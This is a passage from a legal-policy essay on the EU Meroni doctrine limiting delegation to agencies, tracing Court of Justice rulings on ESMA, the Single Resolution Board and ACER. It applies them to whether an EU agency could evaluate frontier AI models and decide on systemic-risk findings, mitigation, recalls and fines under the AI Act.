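This was a generous reading of Article 114, but ENISA had no binding powers. Until the UK brought another case, it was unclear whether the article could also support an agency with such powers.

### The short-selling judgment

Short selling means selling shares one does not own in the hope of buying them at a lower price later. After the 2008 financial crisis, lawmakers feared that short selling could push prices down uncontrollably, and in 2012 they adopted a regulation on it. Article 28 allowed ESMA to restrict or ban short selling across the EU in an emergency. The UK, which had opposed the article during the negotiations, asked the Court to annul it (C-270/12).

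Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen advised the judges to annul Article 28. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013), he accepted that lawmakers could in principle use Article 114 for an agency that takes binding decisions. But Article 28 would let ESMA override a national authority that had declined to act or had acted differently. He thought this would replace national decisions with EU ones rather than harmonise them, so the proper basis would have been Article 352. On delegation, however, he sided with the lawmakers, because they had made "the essential value judgments" themselves instead of leaving them to ESMA.

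The Court upheld Article 28 on every point in January 2014. Its answer on *Meroni* depended on how tightly the regulation confined ESMA. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014) sets out the constraints:

- ESMA could act only against a threat to the financial markets or to the stability of the EU's financial system, and only if the threat had cross-border implications.
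- National authorities must have failed to act, or their measures must have proved inadequate.
- ESMA had to consider how far its measure would address the threat or help national authorities to monitor it.
- The measure must not create a risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which traders move their business to wherever the rules are looser.
- It must not harm the efficiency of markets out of proportion to its benefits, for example by drying up trade or creating uncertainty.
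- ESMA had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the whole financial system, and other bodies where necessary.
- It had to notify the national authorities concerned before acting.
- It had to review each measure at least every three months, so that no measure could become permanent.
- The Commission could adopt delegated acts specifying what counted as a threat.

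The Court also found that Article 28 stayed within the powers lawmakers gave ESMA when they created it, and that the EU courts could review how ESMA used them. So the power was "precisely delineated" and met the *Meroni* conditions.

ESMA still had to judge whether a falling market threatened stability and whether a ban would do more harm than good. The strict reading of *Meroni* would have prohibited this. After 2014, an agency could exercise some discretion if the law stated when it could act, what it had to weigh and how long its measure could last.

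The UK's argument from *Romano* failed because the Treaty now expressly provides for agency acts of general application. The UK also argued that Articles 290 and 291 list the only ways to grant rule-making power and that both give it to the Commission. According to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014), the Court answered that the Treaty articles on judicial review refer to binding acts of agencies, which would make no sense if agencies could never adopt any. The Court added that ESMA's power required professional expertise and belonged to a wider set of rules giving similar powers to national authorities. It did not explain what would happen if lawmakers gave an agency a power identical to those in Articles 290 and 291, and this is still unclear.

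The Court held that harmonisation under Article 114 may include individual measures on a particular product or class of products, and even decisions addressed to particular market participants. As a result, lawmakers can create an agency with binding powers by a qualified majority in the Council, and no single government can block it.

### Banco Popular: who decided?

The next big case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In a resolution, the authorities sell or restructure a bank and make its shareholders and creditors bear losses, instead of putting it through ordinary insolvency. On 7 June 2017 the SRB adopted a resolution scheme that sold Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission endorsed the scheme the same day.

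Shareholders and creditors sued. In 2022 the General Court rejected their claims but held that they could challenge the SRB's scheme itself. The Commission had won, but it appealed because it disputed that the scheme had legal effects of its own. The Court of Justice agreed with the Commission in June 2024 (C-551/22 P).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) may adopt a resolution scheme only if the bank is failing or likely to fail, no alternative would prevent its failure, and resolution is in the public interest. It then chooses the tools, such as a sale, and decides how much money to take from a common fund. It must send the scheme to the Commission, which has 24 hours to endorse it or object to its discretionary aspects. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission can also propose that the Council object because resolution is not in the public interest or because the amount taken from the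 fund should change. If either institution objects to part of the scheme, the SRB has eight hours to change it. If the Council finds that resolution is not in the public interest, the bank is wound up under national law.

According to the summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the scheme bound nobody until the Commission endorsed it, so the shareholders should have sued the Commission. In such a case they can still challenge the SRB's reasoning, because the Commission adopts that reasoning when it endorses a scheme.

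The Court might have reached this result from the wording of the regulation alone, but it used *Meroni* to support its interpretation. Resolving a bank means weighing financial stability, the internal market, public budgets and the interests of shareholders and creditors against each other. If the SRB's scheme took effect regardless of what the Commission decided, an agency would make those choices alone, which would come close to the transfer of responsibility that the Court had condemned in 1958. The regulation avoided this by giving the Commission and the Council the final assessment.

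The Court also clarified the doctrine on three points that matter outside banking. First, it said that the broad discretion an agency may not have is discretion over "the fundamental issues of the policy area", which involves reconciling aims that sometimes conflict. Second, it held that the doctrine applies in the same way to general rules and to decisions about one company, so little remains of *Romano* as a separate test. Third, it refused to split the SRB's scheme into technical parts, for which the SRB would answer, and discretionary parts, for which the Commission would, because the two were "inextricably linked". The Court made this last point to determine which act the shareholders could challenge, so it is weak support for the claim that technical findings can never be separated from policy.

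Critics doubt that the Commission really decides anything in a procedure like this. Simoncini reports two objections to the General Court's 2022 rulings that also apply to the later judgment. Merijn Chamon pointed out that the High Authority also sat as an observer in the scrap-metal bodies and had a veto, yet the delegation to them was still unlawful. Filipe Brito Bastos objected that the Commission could endorse a scheme just by referring to the SRB's reasons, so nobody could tell whether it had considered the scheme properly or rubber-stamped it.

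The Court can fairly answer Chamon that in 1958 the High Authority could only refuse approval, whereas the Commission and the Council can make the SRB rewrite the scheme. Brito Bastos's point is harder to answer, because an institution with a day to examine the rescue of a large bank will usually accept what the agency's specialists have prepared. Requiring the institution to give its own reasons would be the simplest way to show that it had made a choice.

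The ruling can also make it harder for those affected to sue. When the Russian bank Sberbank challenged a resolution, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) that the SRB's scheme was a preparatory act that nobody can challenge separately. The Commission's endorsement has binding effects, as Mondaq's *No standing without direct legal effect* explains, but the Court held that it did not directly concern Sberbank. The bank's challenge therefore failed against both acts.

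### ABLV: an agency may say no by itself

In December 2025 the Grand Chamber, the Court's larger formation for important cases, ruled on a decision about the Latvian bank ABLV, which the SRB had taken without any endorsement (C-602/22 P). In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to designate ABLV as a money-laundering concern, and the bank could no longer make payments in dollars. The European Central Bank concluded that ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary were failing or likely to fail. The SRB agreed, but decided that resolving them was not necessary in the public interest.

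ABLV argued that the SRB had no power to take a formal decision against resolution. The argument looked promising after the 2024 judgment, in which the Court held that the SRB's schemes had no independent legal effect.

The Court dismissed the appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026) explains that the 2024 findings "relate only to the case of resolution schemes" and do not mean that the SRB can never adopt a binding act. The Court treated a refusal differently for two reasons. First, to refuse, the SRB only has to find that one of the legal conditions is missing, so it never reaches the choice of tools, where it would have to balance competing interests. Second, a refusal only ends the SRB's procedure, without imposing measures or committing money. In the Single Resolution Board's announcement, its chair, Dominique Laboureix, welcomed the confirmation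 that the SRB could refuse "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

The reasoning is sensible but slightly oversimplified. Whether a rescue is in the public interest is hardly a technical question, and in the 2024 case the Court stressed that the Council could overrule the SRB on this very condition. After *ABLV*, the SRB needs the consent of the EU's political institutions to find that resolution is in the public interest, but not to find that it isn't. A refusal can also have serious consequences for a bank's owners and customers, even if they arise through national law. Still, the judgment establishes that an agency can take a final decision involving some discretion when the law sets the conditions and the decision itself imposes little.

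### Reviewing technical findings in full

Under *Meroni*, courts must be able to review strictly how a body uses its powers. But judges are rarely engineers or economists, and the EU courts normally intervene in an authority's complex technical assessment only if they find a manifest error. An agency could therefore make technical judgements that nobody outside its staff fully examines.

The Court dealt with this in *ACER v Aquind* (C-46/21 P). Aquind planned an electricity cable between England and France and wanted an exemption from EU rules on how the operators of such cables earn and use their money. The British and French regulators could not agree, so the decision passed to ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, which refused the exemption in 2018. Aquind appealed to ACER's Board of Appeal, which checked the refusal only for manifest errors, as a court would, and upheld it.

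The General Court annulled the Board's decision in 2020, and the Court of Justice dismissed ACER's appeal in March 2023. Lawmakers had required Board members to have experience in the energy sector so that the Board could examine technical questions properly. If the Board, like the courts, looked only for manifest errors, a company would get two light reviews without anyone checking whether the agency had got the substance right.

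An agency with a board of appeal therefore has to let that board redo the technical assessment where necessary. This review makes a technical power easier to defend against a *Meroni* challenge, but it is expensive because the agency needs a second group of specialists who did not take part in the original decision. A board of appeal cannot make a delegation of broad policy discretion lawful, because the board is part of the agency and the Treaties name neither of them.

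### Does Meroni still bind?

Patrin describes a debate among scholars over the doctrine's reach, which grew in the 1990s as the EU created more agencies. Some, including Renaud Dehousse and Edoardo Chiti, argued that *Meroni* did not directly apply to agencies, because the 1958 case concerned an institution that had handed its own powers to private bodies, whereas Parliament and the Council set up modern agencies by law. Others, including Giandomenico Majone, thought it applied but prohibited only the delegation of basic policy choices. The Court rejected the first view in 2014 and has moved towards the second.

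Simoncini argues that *Meroni* has eroded both in practice and in law. In practice, she argues, agencies issue guidelines and recommendations that are formally optional but difficult for national authorities and companies to ignore, because they may have to explain why they deviate, and the agency may publish the names of those who do not comply. She quotes the legal scholar Paul Craig on the aviation agency's certification specifications, which the industry regards as binding although they lack the force of law. *Meroni* does not prevent any of this. The Council's own lawyers likewise considered proposed ESMA recommendations lawful because national authorities would remain free to disregard them, European Interest reported.

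EU agencies' formal powers have grown too. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) notes that ESMA can investigate and fine certain financial firms directly, and that the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority will supervise 40 large cross-border financial groups with similar powers. In 2014, 2024 and 2025, the Court upheld the arrangement it was reviewing.

The opposite view relies on the 2024 judgment. The Court called the balance of powers a fundamental guarantee and denied an agency any independent say over its most important decisions, though it could have treated *Meroni* as outdated case law from the coal and steel era. Simoncini herself considers the ruling a setback for agency autonomy. She sees two competing models in the case law. Under the 2014 model an agency can act alone within statutory limits, while under the 2024 model it has to share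 its assessment with the Commission. In her view the Court has not said when each model applies.

*ABLV*, which the Court decided after she wrote, offers a partial answer. The Court looked at how much balancing the decision required and how it affected the people concerned, so it is difficult to argue that the 2024 judgment restored a general ban on agency discretion. But those who say that *Meroni* rarely binds put too much weight on the lack of annulments. Lawmakers gave the Commission and the Council their roles in bank resolution because they expected a *Meroni* challenge otherwise. Courts seldom need to enforce a rule that lawmakers already follow when drafting, so the lack of annulments is poor evidence of how much the rule matters.

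The more serious weakness is the line between technical assessment and policy choice. *Bounded Discretion in EU Law* calls this a difficult distinction that has shaped how EU lawyers think about discretion, including in the ESMA case. Simoncini would abandon it because, she argues, complex technical assessments "are not neutral and may require some value judgments". Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough requires such judgments. She would instead ask whether lawmakers have already set the priorities. If they have, an agency could use judgement in applying them. This is close to what Jääskinen advised in 2013 and seems the better approach, because it requires lawmakers to make the political choice openly and does not require judges to pretend that experts never make one. The Court has not explicitly adopted this approach.

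### Tests for a proposed power

Someone drafting an agency's power, or challenging one in court, can work through the following questions, although the judgments do not provide a formula.

1. Does the agency's act bind anyone? If it only advises or recommends, and another authority is free to decide otherwise, *Meroni* does not stand in the way.
2. Is there a Treaty basis? Under Article 114 the agency's tasks must be closely linked to the rules being harmonised and must improve the internal market. The agency may take decisions about individual companies.
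3. Does the law grant the power expressly and define it? An agency cannot infer a binding power from a general description of its mission.
4. Who chooses between conflicting aims? If the agency would have to settle the fundamental questions of a policy, it cannot have the final say. If lawmakers have set the priorities, it may use some discretion in applying them.
5. Do objective conditions limit the agency? The short-selling case offers a model, with a defined trigger, factors to weigh, duties to consult and a time limit. A power does not need every one of these features, but a power with none of them would probably fail.
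6. What does the decision do? An agency can more easily take a final decision that a legal condition is missing than one that imposes measures or commits money.
7. If wide discretion remains, can the Commission or the Council change the substance of the decision? A right to say yes or no was insufficient in 1958. The institution also needs enough information and time to form its own view, and it must answer for the result in court.
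8. Can the affected company get a proper review? It needs reasons and an act that it can challenge. If the agency has a board of appeal, that board must examine the technical findings in full.

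## Technical judgement and policy choice in evaluating a model

Some people want to move the supervision of frontier models from the Commission to an EU agency. Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, for example, argues for a stronger body at EU level, partly to improve risk assessment and make policy more coherent. The case law on delegation suggests an objection to any such agency:

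1. Evaluating frontier models requires wide discretion.
2. EU law forbids giving wide discretion to an agency.
3. Oversight works only if the body that evaluates a model also decides what to do about it.

Therefore no agency can hold the full power to evaluate frontier models and act on the results.

The argument depends on its last premise because, without it, an agency could lawfully run the tests and leave every decision to the Commission.

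### Does evaluation require wide discretion?

Evaluators testing whether a model can help someone break into computer networks have to choose the tasks, the tools the model gets, the number of attempts it may make and the score at which they would start to worry. Two competent teams can choose differently without either making a mistake, so these choices look a lot like wide discretion.

The natural reply is that *Meroni* concerns discretion over policy, such as weighing public safety against the interests of European business. An engineer deciding how often to repeat a test is instead trying to find out a fact, and other engineers can judge whether she chose well.

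This reply works well when a profession agrees on its methods. A laboratory that measures the lead in a toy follows a standard procedure and compares the result with a legal limit, and nobody thinks it is making policy. There is no equivalent procedure for frontier models. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), from the research organisations RAND and Interface, found no standards to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose models, although the AI Act already required such evaluations.

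Things have improved only slowly since then. The Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, and found key shortcomings. Its report, *AI benchmarking* (2025), describes particular concerns about using benchmarks to assess high-impact capabilities, safety and systemic risk, all of which the AI Office has to assess. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) was still trying to work out what a sound safety benchmark would look like. According to Lawfare, an international network that includes the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea was still developing shared approaches to evaluation in May 2026.

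Without an agreed method, a choice that looks technical can decide the outcome. Suppose a model completes a particular hacking task one time in ten. If evaluators give it a single attempt, they will usually record a failure. If they give it ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Which figure is right depends partly on whether a real attacker could keep trying without getting caught, which is a factual question. Often nobody will know the answer, so someone has to decide how cautious to be. Engineering skill alone can't settle that decision, because it requires weighing the risk of missing a dangerous model against the burden of restricting a harmless one.

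Evaluating a model currently requires some policy discretion, mostly about how to act under uncertainty. Lawmakers could settle much of this in advance, which would leave evaluators with a narrower job.

### Does EU law forbid it?

EU law forbids giving an agency wide discretion over policy, but how much discretion an agency has depends on how lawmakers write the statute. The Court accepted ESMA's short-selling power because the regulation placed strict conditions on it, even though economists have no settled test for when a falling market threatens financial stability. Unsettled science makes such conditions harder to write, but a power that depends on it can still be lawful.

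Lawmakers can also give the Commission the final say. Simoncini points out that the General Court, in its 2022 rulings on Banco Popular, treated the Commission's informed participation as enough and did not require tight conditions on the agency as well. The Court of Justice later rejected part of that reasoning but still relied on the Commission's role. Lawmakers can therefore limit an agency with criteria, the Commission's endorsement, or a mix of the two.

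Bruegel goes further and describes *Meroni* as superseded over the years, citing the creation of the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in 2024 as confirmation that large delegations are compatible with EU law. This is weak evidence, because Parliament and the Council cannot settle what the Treaties allow by passing a law. The courts have also had little to review, since Bruegel itself expects AMLA to take about four years to become fully operational.

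An agency could also publish guidance on how to test a model, and providers would find it hard to ignore even though it would not be binding. Companies have some protection against such guidance. In the FBF case (C-911/19), which Simoncini discusses, the Court agreed to review the European Banking Authority's guidelines after a national court asked whether they were valid, although it still would not let anyone seek the annulment of a non-binding act directly. This protection may help AI companies less, because the Commission enforces the rules on models centrally and few disputes about them will start in national courts.

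### Must the evaluator also decide?

A regulator has good practical reasons to let the people who tested a model decide what happens next. They know which results were solid and which depended on a lucky prompt. A written summary leaves out some of this knowledge, and a decision-maker who cannot follow the technical argument will either accept whatever the testers recommend or hesitate because the provider's experts sound equally convincing. Providers may also cooperate more readily with an evaluator that can take action against them.

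One drawback of combining evaluation with decisions on measures is that evaluators who have spent months building a case may become attached to their tests. A separate decision-maker is more likely to ask whether the method was sound. The AI Act already allows this separation, because independent experts can run an evaluation while the Commission decides on measures. To get cooperation, an agency would need the power to demand access and a credible penalty for refusal, but not the power to order a recall.

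The premise is most convincing when a decision is urgent. If a model is helping criminals attack hospitals this week, waiting a month for a second institution to read the file is a serious problem. But the banking rules allow an agency and the Commission to decide what happens to a large bank within about a day, so lawmakers can design shared decision procedures that work quickly. It is unclear whether the Commission exercises its own judgement at that speed.

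The objection therefore rules out only an agency that would take every decision under the present Act's loose wording, including how much risk the public should bear. An agency could still take some of the decisions, depending on what each involves.

### The decisions in an evaluation

Designating a model as posing systemic risk is close to arithmetic above the 10^25 threshold and a policy choice below it. Providers of models above the threshold have two weeks to notify the Commission under the European Commission's *Article 52*. For models below it, the Commission applies seven criteria, which in Mishcon de Reya's edition range from the number of parameters to the number of registered users. The Act gives these criteria no weights, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for "an overall assessment", so two officials could apply all seven honestly and disagree.

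Lawmakers could narrow the choice by attaching numbers to the criteria. The Act already does this for one criterion by presuming that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model to capture risks such as bias, which can matter in a popular model that is far from the technological frontier. An agency could do the counting, but someone with political responsibility should decide whether a mediocre but popular model deserves the strictest supervision. Even the counting method may need to be adopted with care, because the Commission lost its case against Meta and TikTok over how it had adopted one.

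Requesting information is mainly technical, and the formal rules that bind the Commission could bind an agency too. The agency's discretion lies in choosing whom to ask. Bruegel notes that a regulator can distort enforcement by doing nothing, and that outsiders find this hard to prove because they don't know what the regulator knew. A law could require the agency to open a file after certain events, such as a serious incident or an alert from the Scientific Panel, and to give reasons if it then drops the matter.

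Choosing the tests is a technical judgement, provided someone else has decided which harms matter. An agency that tests for cyberattacks but never for manipulation of users has in effect decided that manipulation is less important. Parliament and the Council could list the risks to test for and leave the methods to the agency, which would publish its protocol in advance. The protocol might require repeated runs, at least two different methods for each risk and a record of how hard the evaluators tried to get the best performance out of the model. The agency could keep the test questions secret so that providers don't train on them.

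Interpreting the results is the most technical decision. The agency has to judge, for example, whether a high score on practice tasks means that the model could attack a real company, or whether the differences between two runs are just noise. Some answers to these questions are better than others, even when experts disagree. The law could require the agency to report its uncertainty and reply to the provider's criticisms, and could let a board of appeal redo the analysis. It should also set the standard of proof, because showing that a model is "almost certainly dangerous" takes more evidence than showing that it is "probably dangerous", and choosing between these standards isn't a scientific decision.

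Finding a "systemic risk" involves both technical judgement and policy choice. Evaluators can measure part of the definition by comparing a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. But the definition also requires a "significant impact" on the EU market, and the Act doesn't say how much harm counts or how likely it must be. As the law stands, the finding is therefore mainly a policy choice. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" approach that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. If lawmakers adopted a similar approach and set a level for each trigger, the finding would become largely technical. However, the paper describes the safety benchmarks as still in development, so the levels would be provisional at best.

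The problem with an agency making the first finding of systemic risk under the current definition is that it would be choosing how much risk Europeans should accept. Bruegel would instead draw the legal line at decisions that set precedents to the point where they resemble rule-making. The first finding would certainly do that, because every other provider would study it. But this test isn't quite right, because the Court allowed ESMA to adopt measures that apply to a whole market, and in 2024 it treated general rules and individual decisions alike.

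Ordering mitigation is also mainly a policy choice at present. The Act first requires a "serious and substantiated concern", which is a decent trigger, but it leaves the choice of measure open. A provider might block some topics, check the identity of certain users or delay a feature. Each option burdens different people, and a filter that stops criminals may also stop the security researchers who repair software. Bruegel similarly counts the adequacy of mitigation among the Commission's discretionary judgements, because the assessment is complex and may be partly subjective. A law could require the agency to choose, from a list of permitted measures, the least restrictive one that brings the risk below a stated level.

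Recalling a model is a policy choice, because thousands of businesses may depend on it, its competitors would benefit, and a foreign government may object. An agency guided only by the words "necessary and appropriate" in Article 93 would struggle to defend a recall in court. Lawmakers could instead give the agency a narrow emergency power, modelled on the short-selling rules, to suspend sales for a few weeks when a defined threat exists and milder measures have failed. The Commission would keep the power to withdraw a model permanently.

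Clear rules can make setting a fine a mostly technical task. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the current ceiling is €3 billion. The Act requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement but does not specify how much weight each carries. A fixed scale, with a starting amount for each infringement and set increases for repetition or concealment, would remove most of the discretion. The Court can also replace a fine with its own figure, so a company gets a fuller review of a fine than of most other decisions. An agency may therefore find it easier to defend a very large fine than a modest restriction on how a model works.

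An agency could probably also close a case by itself. In *ABLV*, the Court held that the bank resolution agency needed no endorsement to refuse to act, partly because a refusal imposes nothing. This reasoning fits AI less well because if an agency wrongly clears a model, members of the public suffer, and they would struggle to show that the decision concerned them directly enough to sue. The European Commission's procedural rules let it reopen a closed fining case if the systemic risks change significantly. A law creating an agency should let the agency reopen cases on the same ground and let the Commission ask it to do so.

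### A model on both sides of a threshold

A hypothetical case shows how these decisions are related. A company sells a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, so nobody disputes its legal category. The company's safety policy treats the model as dangerous if it completes at least 60% of the tasks in a hacking test. An official evaluator runs two such tests. The model completes 63 of 100 short tasks that each involve one software flaw, and 26 of 50 longer tasks (52%) that imitate an attack on a whole network.

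The company objects that the evaluator gave the model ten attempts at each short task, and says the score would be 41% with one attempt. The evaluator replies that real attackers try more than once.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If the tasks are a fair sample of the kind of work each test represents, then with a 95% margin of error, the short-task score is between roughly 54% and 72% and the long-task score is between 38% and 66%, so both ranges include 60%. More tasks would narrow the ranges but would not resolve the disagreement about attempts.

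The company's 60% threshold has no legal force. It can help show that the company ignored its own warning, but the EU would be unwise to adopt it as the legal test, because the company could raise it to 70% next year. A score below the threshold also does not prove that the model is safe.

No court has ruled on an AI agency, so the following table applies the banking and securities judgments by analogy. The middle column assumes that lawmakers have added the criteria described above.

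| Step | Commission evaluates | Agency with bounded powers | Agency with Commission endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand access to the model | Commission | Agency | Agency |
| Choose and repeat the tests | Commission, or experts it appoints | Agency, under a published protocol | Agency |
| Decide what the scores show | Commission | Agency, with full review by a board of appeal | Agency, but the Commission can question the analysis |
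| Find a systemic risk | Commission | Agency, if the law sets the level of risk; otherwise the Commission | Agency proposes, Commission decides |
| Order stronger safeguards | Commission | Agency, from a list in the law | Agency proposes, Commission decides |
| Take the model off the market | Commission | Agency for a short emergency; Commission permanently | Agency proposes, Commission decides |
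| Fine the company | Commission | Agency, using a fixed scale | Agency with a fixed scale; otherwise the Commission |

If the Commission runs the evaluation, it can take every step itself. It could decide that ten attempts are realistic, find a systemic risk and ask the company to check the identity of users who request help with hacking. It would still have to explain why it gave more weight to the short tasks. A court would probably not replace the Commission's scientific view with its own, but it could annul a decision that ignored the 52% figure.

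The company might have trouble making its argument. The Commission can order it to switch off its logs of the evaluation, so it may not know exactly what the evaluators did. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, a company can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings that precede a fine. If the Commission orders the company to add safeguards without fining it, the company would have to rely on its general right to be heard and the right to see one's file in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

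A fine would be harder to justify than an order at this stage, because the Commission has to show intent or negligence and the company has an honest disagreement about method. The Commission would have a better case for a fine if the company had never tested for hacking ability, or if it ignored the order.

When two tests of a model conflict, whether an agency with bounded powers can act depends on what the law says. Lawmakers might let it act when a model exceeds the legal level on either test, or only when it exceeds the level on both. If each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and correctly flags 80% of dangerous ones, and the errors are independent, an "either" rule would catch 96% of dangerous models and wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless ones. A "both" rule would wrongly flag only one harmless model in 400, but it would miss 36% of the dangerous ones.

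This is the unstated policy choice in the dispute, and lawmakers could make it without knowing anything about a particular model. If the law set the level at 60% and used the "both" rule, the agency could not act on the invented model, even if its staff were worried. Under the "either" rule, it could. Tight criteria make an agency's power easier to defend but leave the agency less able to respond to evidence nobody anticipated. Providers will also learn the criteria, and some will train their models to stay just below the level set in law.

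Endorsement avoids some of that rigidity. The agency could send the Commission both results, the company's criticism and its own recommendation. The Commission could then ask for a third test, choose a milder measure or decline to act. If the company went to court, it would challenge the Commission's decision. Few models will need a decision overnight, so the Commission could have weeks instead of the single day it gets for a failing bank. But it would need its own staff who understand why the number of attempts matters, or it would just sign whatever the agency decided. Good evaluators are scarce, so the EU would find it hard to staff two teams.

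### Is the AI Act just product regulation?

Bruegel sees a lower *Meroni* risk for the AI Act than for the Digital Markets Act, whose powers resemble those the Treaty itself gives the Commission in competition cases. It argues that the AI Act is primarily product regulation, so the enforcer mostly checks whether companies have developed their systems properly and met the standards, "a function that has little discretion". It says the same of general-purpose models, citing the provider's duty to keep information about training up to date.

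Anyone can check whether a provider has written the required documentation, and an agency could fine those that haven't without making economic policy. The argument that evaluation involves little discretion is much less convincing for dangerous capabilities. Product regulation involves little discretion because somebody has already settled how to test the product and what counts as a pass. A laboratory testing toys for lead has a set procedure and a legal limit, while the evaluator of a frontier model has several disputed procedures to choose from and no legal limit to apply.

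Bruegel's own analysis also treats designating models and judging whether mitigation is adequate as discretionary. It warns that systemic risks are not yet well defined in practice, which leaves room for political use. Its claim of a lower risk is best read as a comparison with the Digital Markets Act and a description of the routine part of the regulator's work.

Bruegel doesn't recommend creating an AI agency yet. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules on general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them in a hurry after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Three years later, the Commission proposed amending the Act before all of it applied. Bruegel concludes that moving enforcement out of the Commission would take expertise away from the people who still have to rewrite the law. This instability also creates a legal difficulty that Bruegel doesn't develop, because an agency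 needs criteria to limit its discretion, and lawmakers who keep being surprised by the technology will struggle to write criteria that last.

### Leaving only designation with the Commission

Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, are more willing to delegate. They want to separate political decisions about scope from technical decisions about enforcement, so they would let the Commission decide which models fall under the systemic-risk rules and make a new agency responsible for investigations, audits, inspections, fines and remedies. They argue that *Meroni* permits this as long as the agency's powers are "technically defined, objectively triggered, and fully reviewable".

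Separating designation from enforcement makes sense for online platforms, where a company may fight hard over whether it belongs in the regulated group. It suits frontier models less well. Most of them enter the category through the compute presumption, so designation is often easy. Deciding whether the risk is too high and what the provider must do about it is harder, and that happens after designation. Zenner and Koomen call everything after designation "downstream technical enforcement", but this includes remedies, and with them the mitigation decisions that Bruegel considers discretionary.

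Article 93 lets the Commission recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". That test isn't an objective trigger, so the power fails the conditions Zenner and Koomen set for handing it to an agency. An amendment would therefore have to add new criteria to the Act as well as replace the Commission's name with the agency's. They admit that large enforcement powers, limited Commission oversight and the Court as the ultimate check leave a constitutional tension that their design "mitigates but does not fully resolve". For frontier models, much of that tension comes from the wording of Article 93, which lawmakers can change without amending the Treaties.

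Zenner and Koomen respond to the worry about instability by proposing the agency for the EU's 2028–2034 budget period, when the relevant parts of the Act will have been in force for two years. Two years of enforcement would help, because the AI Office will have run real evaluations and seen how providers challenge them, but time alone doesn't produce a reliable test. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published a collection of outside studies that were still proposing ways to identify high-impact capabilities, measure reach and tell when a modified model counts as a new one. A better sign that an agency could take over would be independent teams usually reaching the same conclusion when they test the same model.

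Until then, it would be safer to let an agency demand access, run and interpret tests, and fine companies that obstruct it. The Commission would keep the power to decide contested designations, set the acceptable level of risk and withdraw a model permanently. The agency would have less power than Zenner and Koomen want, but more than an advisory body.

Lawmakers could let the division between technical judgement and policy choice shift as evaluation methods improve. The Commission can already add benchmarks to the AI Act through delegated acts, and it could use them to specify what counted as a threat under the short-selling rules. A similar power could let the Commission set and revise the thresholds at which a test result requires an agency to act. Parliament and the Council would still have to make the basic choice about acceptable risk in the law itself, because a delegated act cannot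 contain a law's essential elements.

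## Direct supervision: how ESMA acquired it

ESMA, the securities markets agency whose emergency power over short selling the Court upheld in 2014, also supervises some companies directly. It decides whether they may operate, inspects their offices and fines them without needing the Commission's endorsement. An EU agency for frontier models would need much the same powers. ESMA acquired them gradually, starting in 2011 with credit rating agencies, a small group of companies that hardly anyone in Europe had supervised before.

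### Starting with credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed, and in Europe they were subject to little more than a voluntary code. Regulation 1060/2009 required them to register. An agency sent its application to a committee of national regulators, and the regulator in its home country decided, working with a "college" of regulators from other countries where the agency mattered. This was clumsy for a firm like Moody's, which had subsidiaries in several member states and so had several home regulators.

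Lawmakers replaced the arrangement almost at once. ESMA opened in January 2011, and Regulation 513/2011 made it the only supervisor of rating agencies from 1 July that year. National regulators still finished the applications they had received by September 2010, so they, rather than ESMA, registered the three largest agencies in October 2011.

National regulators gave up little when ESMA took over supervision of rating agencies. They had had that responsibility for less than two years, and the market leaders were American, so few governments had a domestic company to protect.

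Later mandates came one at a time. ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group (2026), in its *own initiative report on the future of supervision for EU financial markets*, notes that lawmakers granted them through separate laws on each kind of company instead of through ESMA's founding regulation. The main ones are:

| Companies | What they do | When ESMA's supervision began |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies | Grade borrowers | July 2011 |
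| Trade repositories | Keep records of derivatives trades | November 2013, with the first registrations |
| Systemic clearing houses outside the EU | Stand between buyers and sellers, so that one side's default does not ruin the other | January 2021, for two in London |
| Securitisation repositories | Keep records of loans that banks have bundled into securities | June 2021 |
| Larger data reporting providers | Publish trades and report them to regulators | January 2022 |
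| Administrators of critical benchmarks | Run reference rates such as Euribor | January 2022 |
| ESG rating providers | Grade companies on environmental and social matters | July 2026 |

ESMA also supervises the firms that review European green bonds and those that combine trading data from many exchanges into a single feed. It and the EU's banking and insurance authorities jointly oversee technology suppliers that are critical to the financial sector.

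Most of these companies were either new to regulation or based outside the EU, so national authorities lost little power when ESMA began supervising them. The exceptions are benchmarks and data reporting, which ESMA took over from national authorities. These were what remained of a much larger plan. In 2017 the Commission had proposed that ESMA also supervise certain investment funds and approve certain prospectuses, the documents companies publish when they offer securities to the public. It also wanted ESMA to have an independent executive board. Parliament and the Council dropped nearly all of this in 2019.

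### Fines by formula

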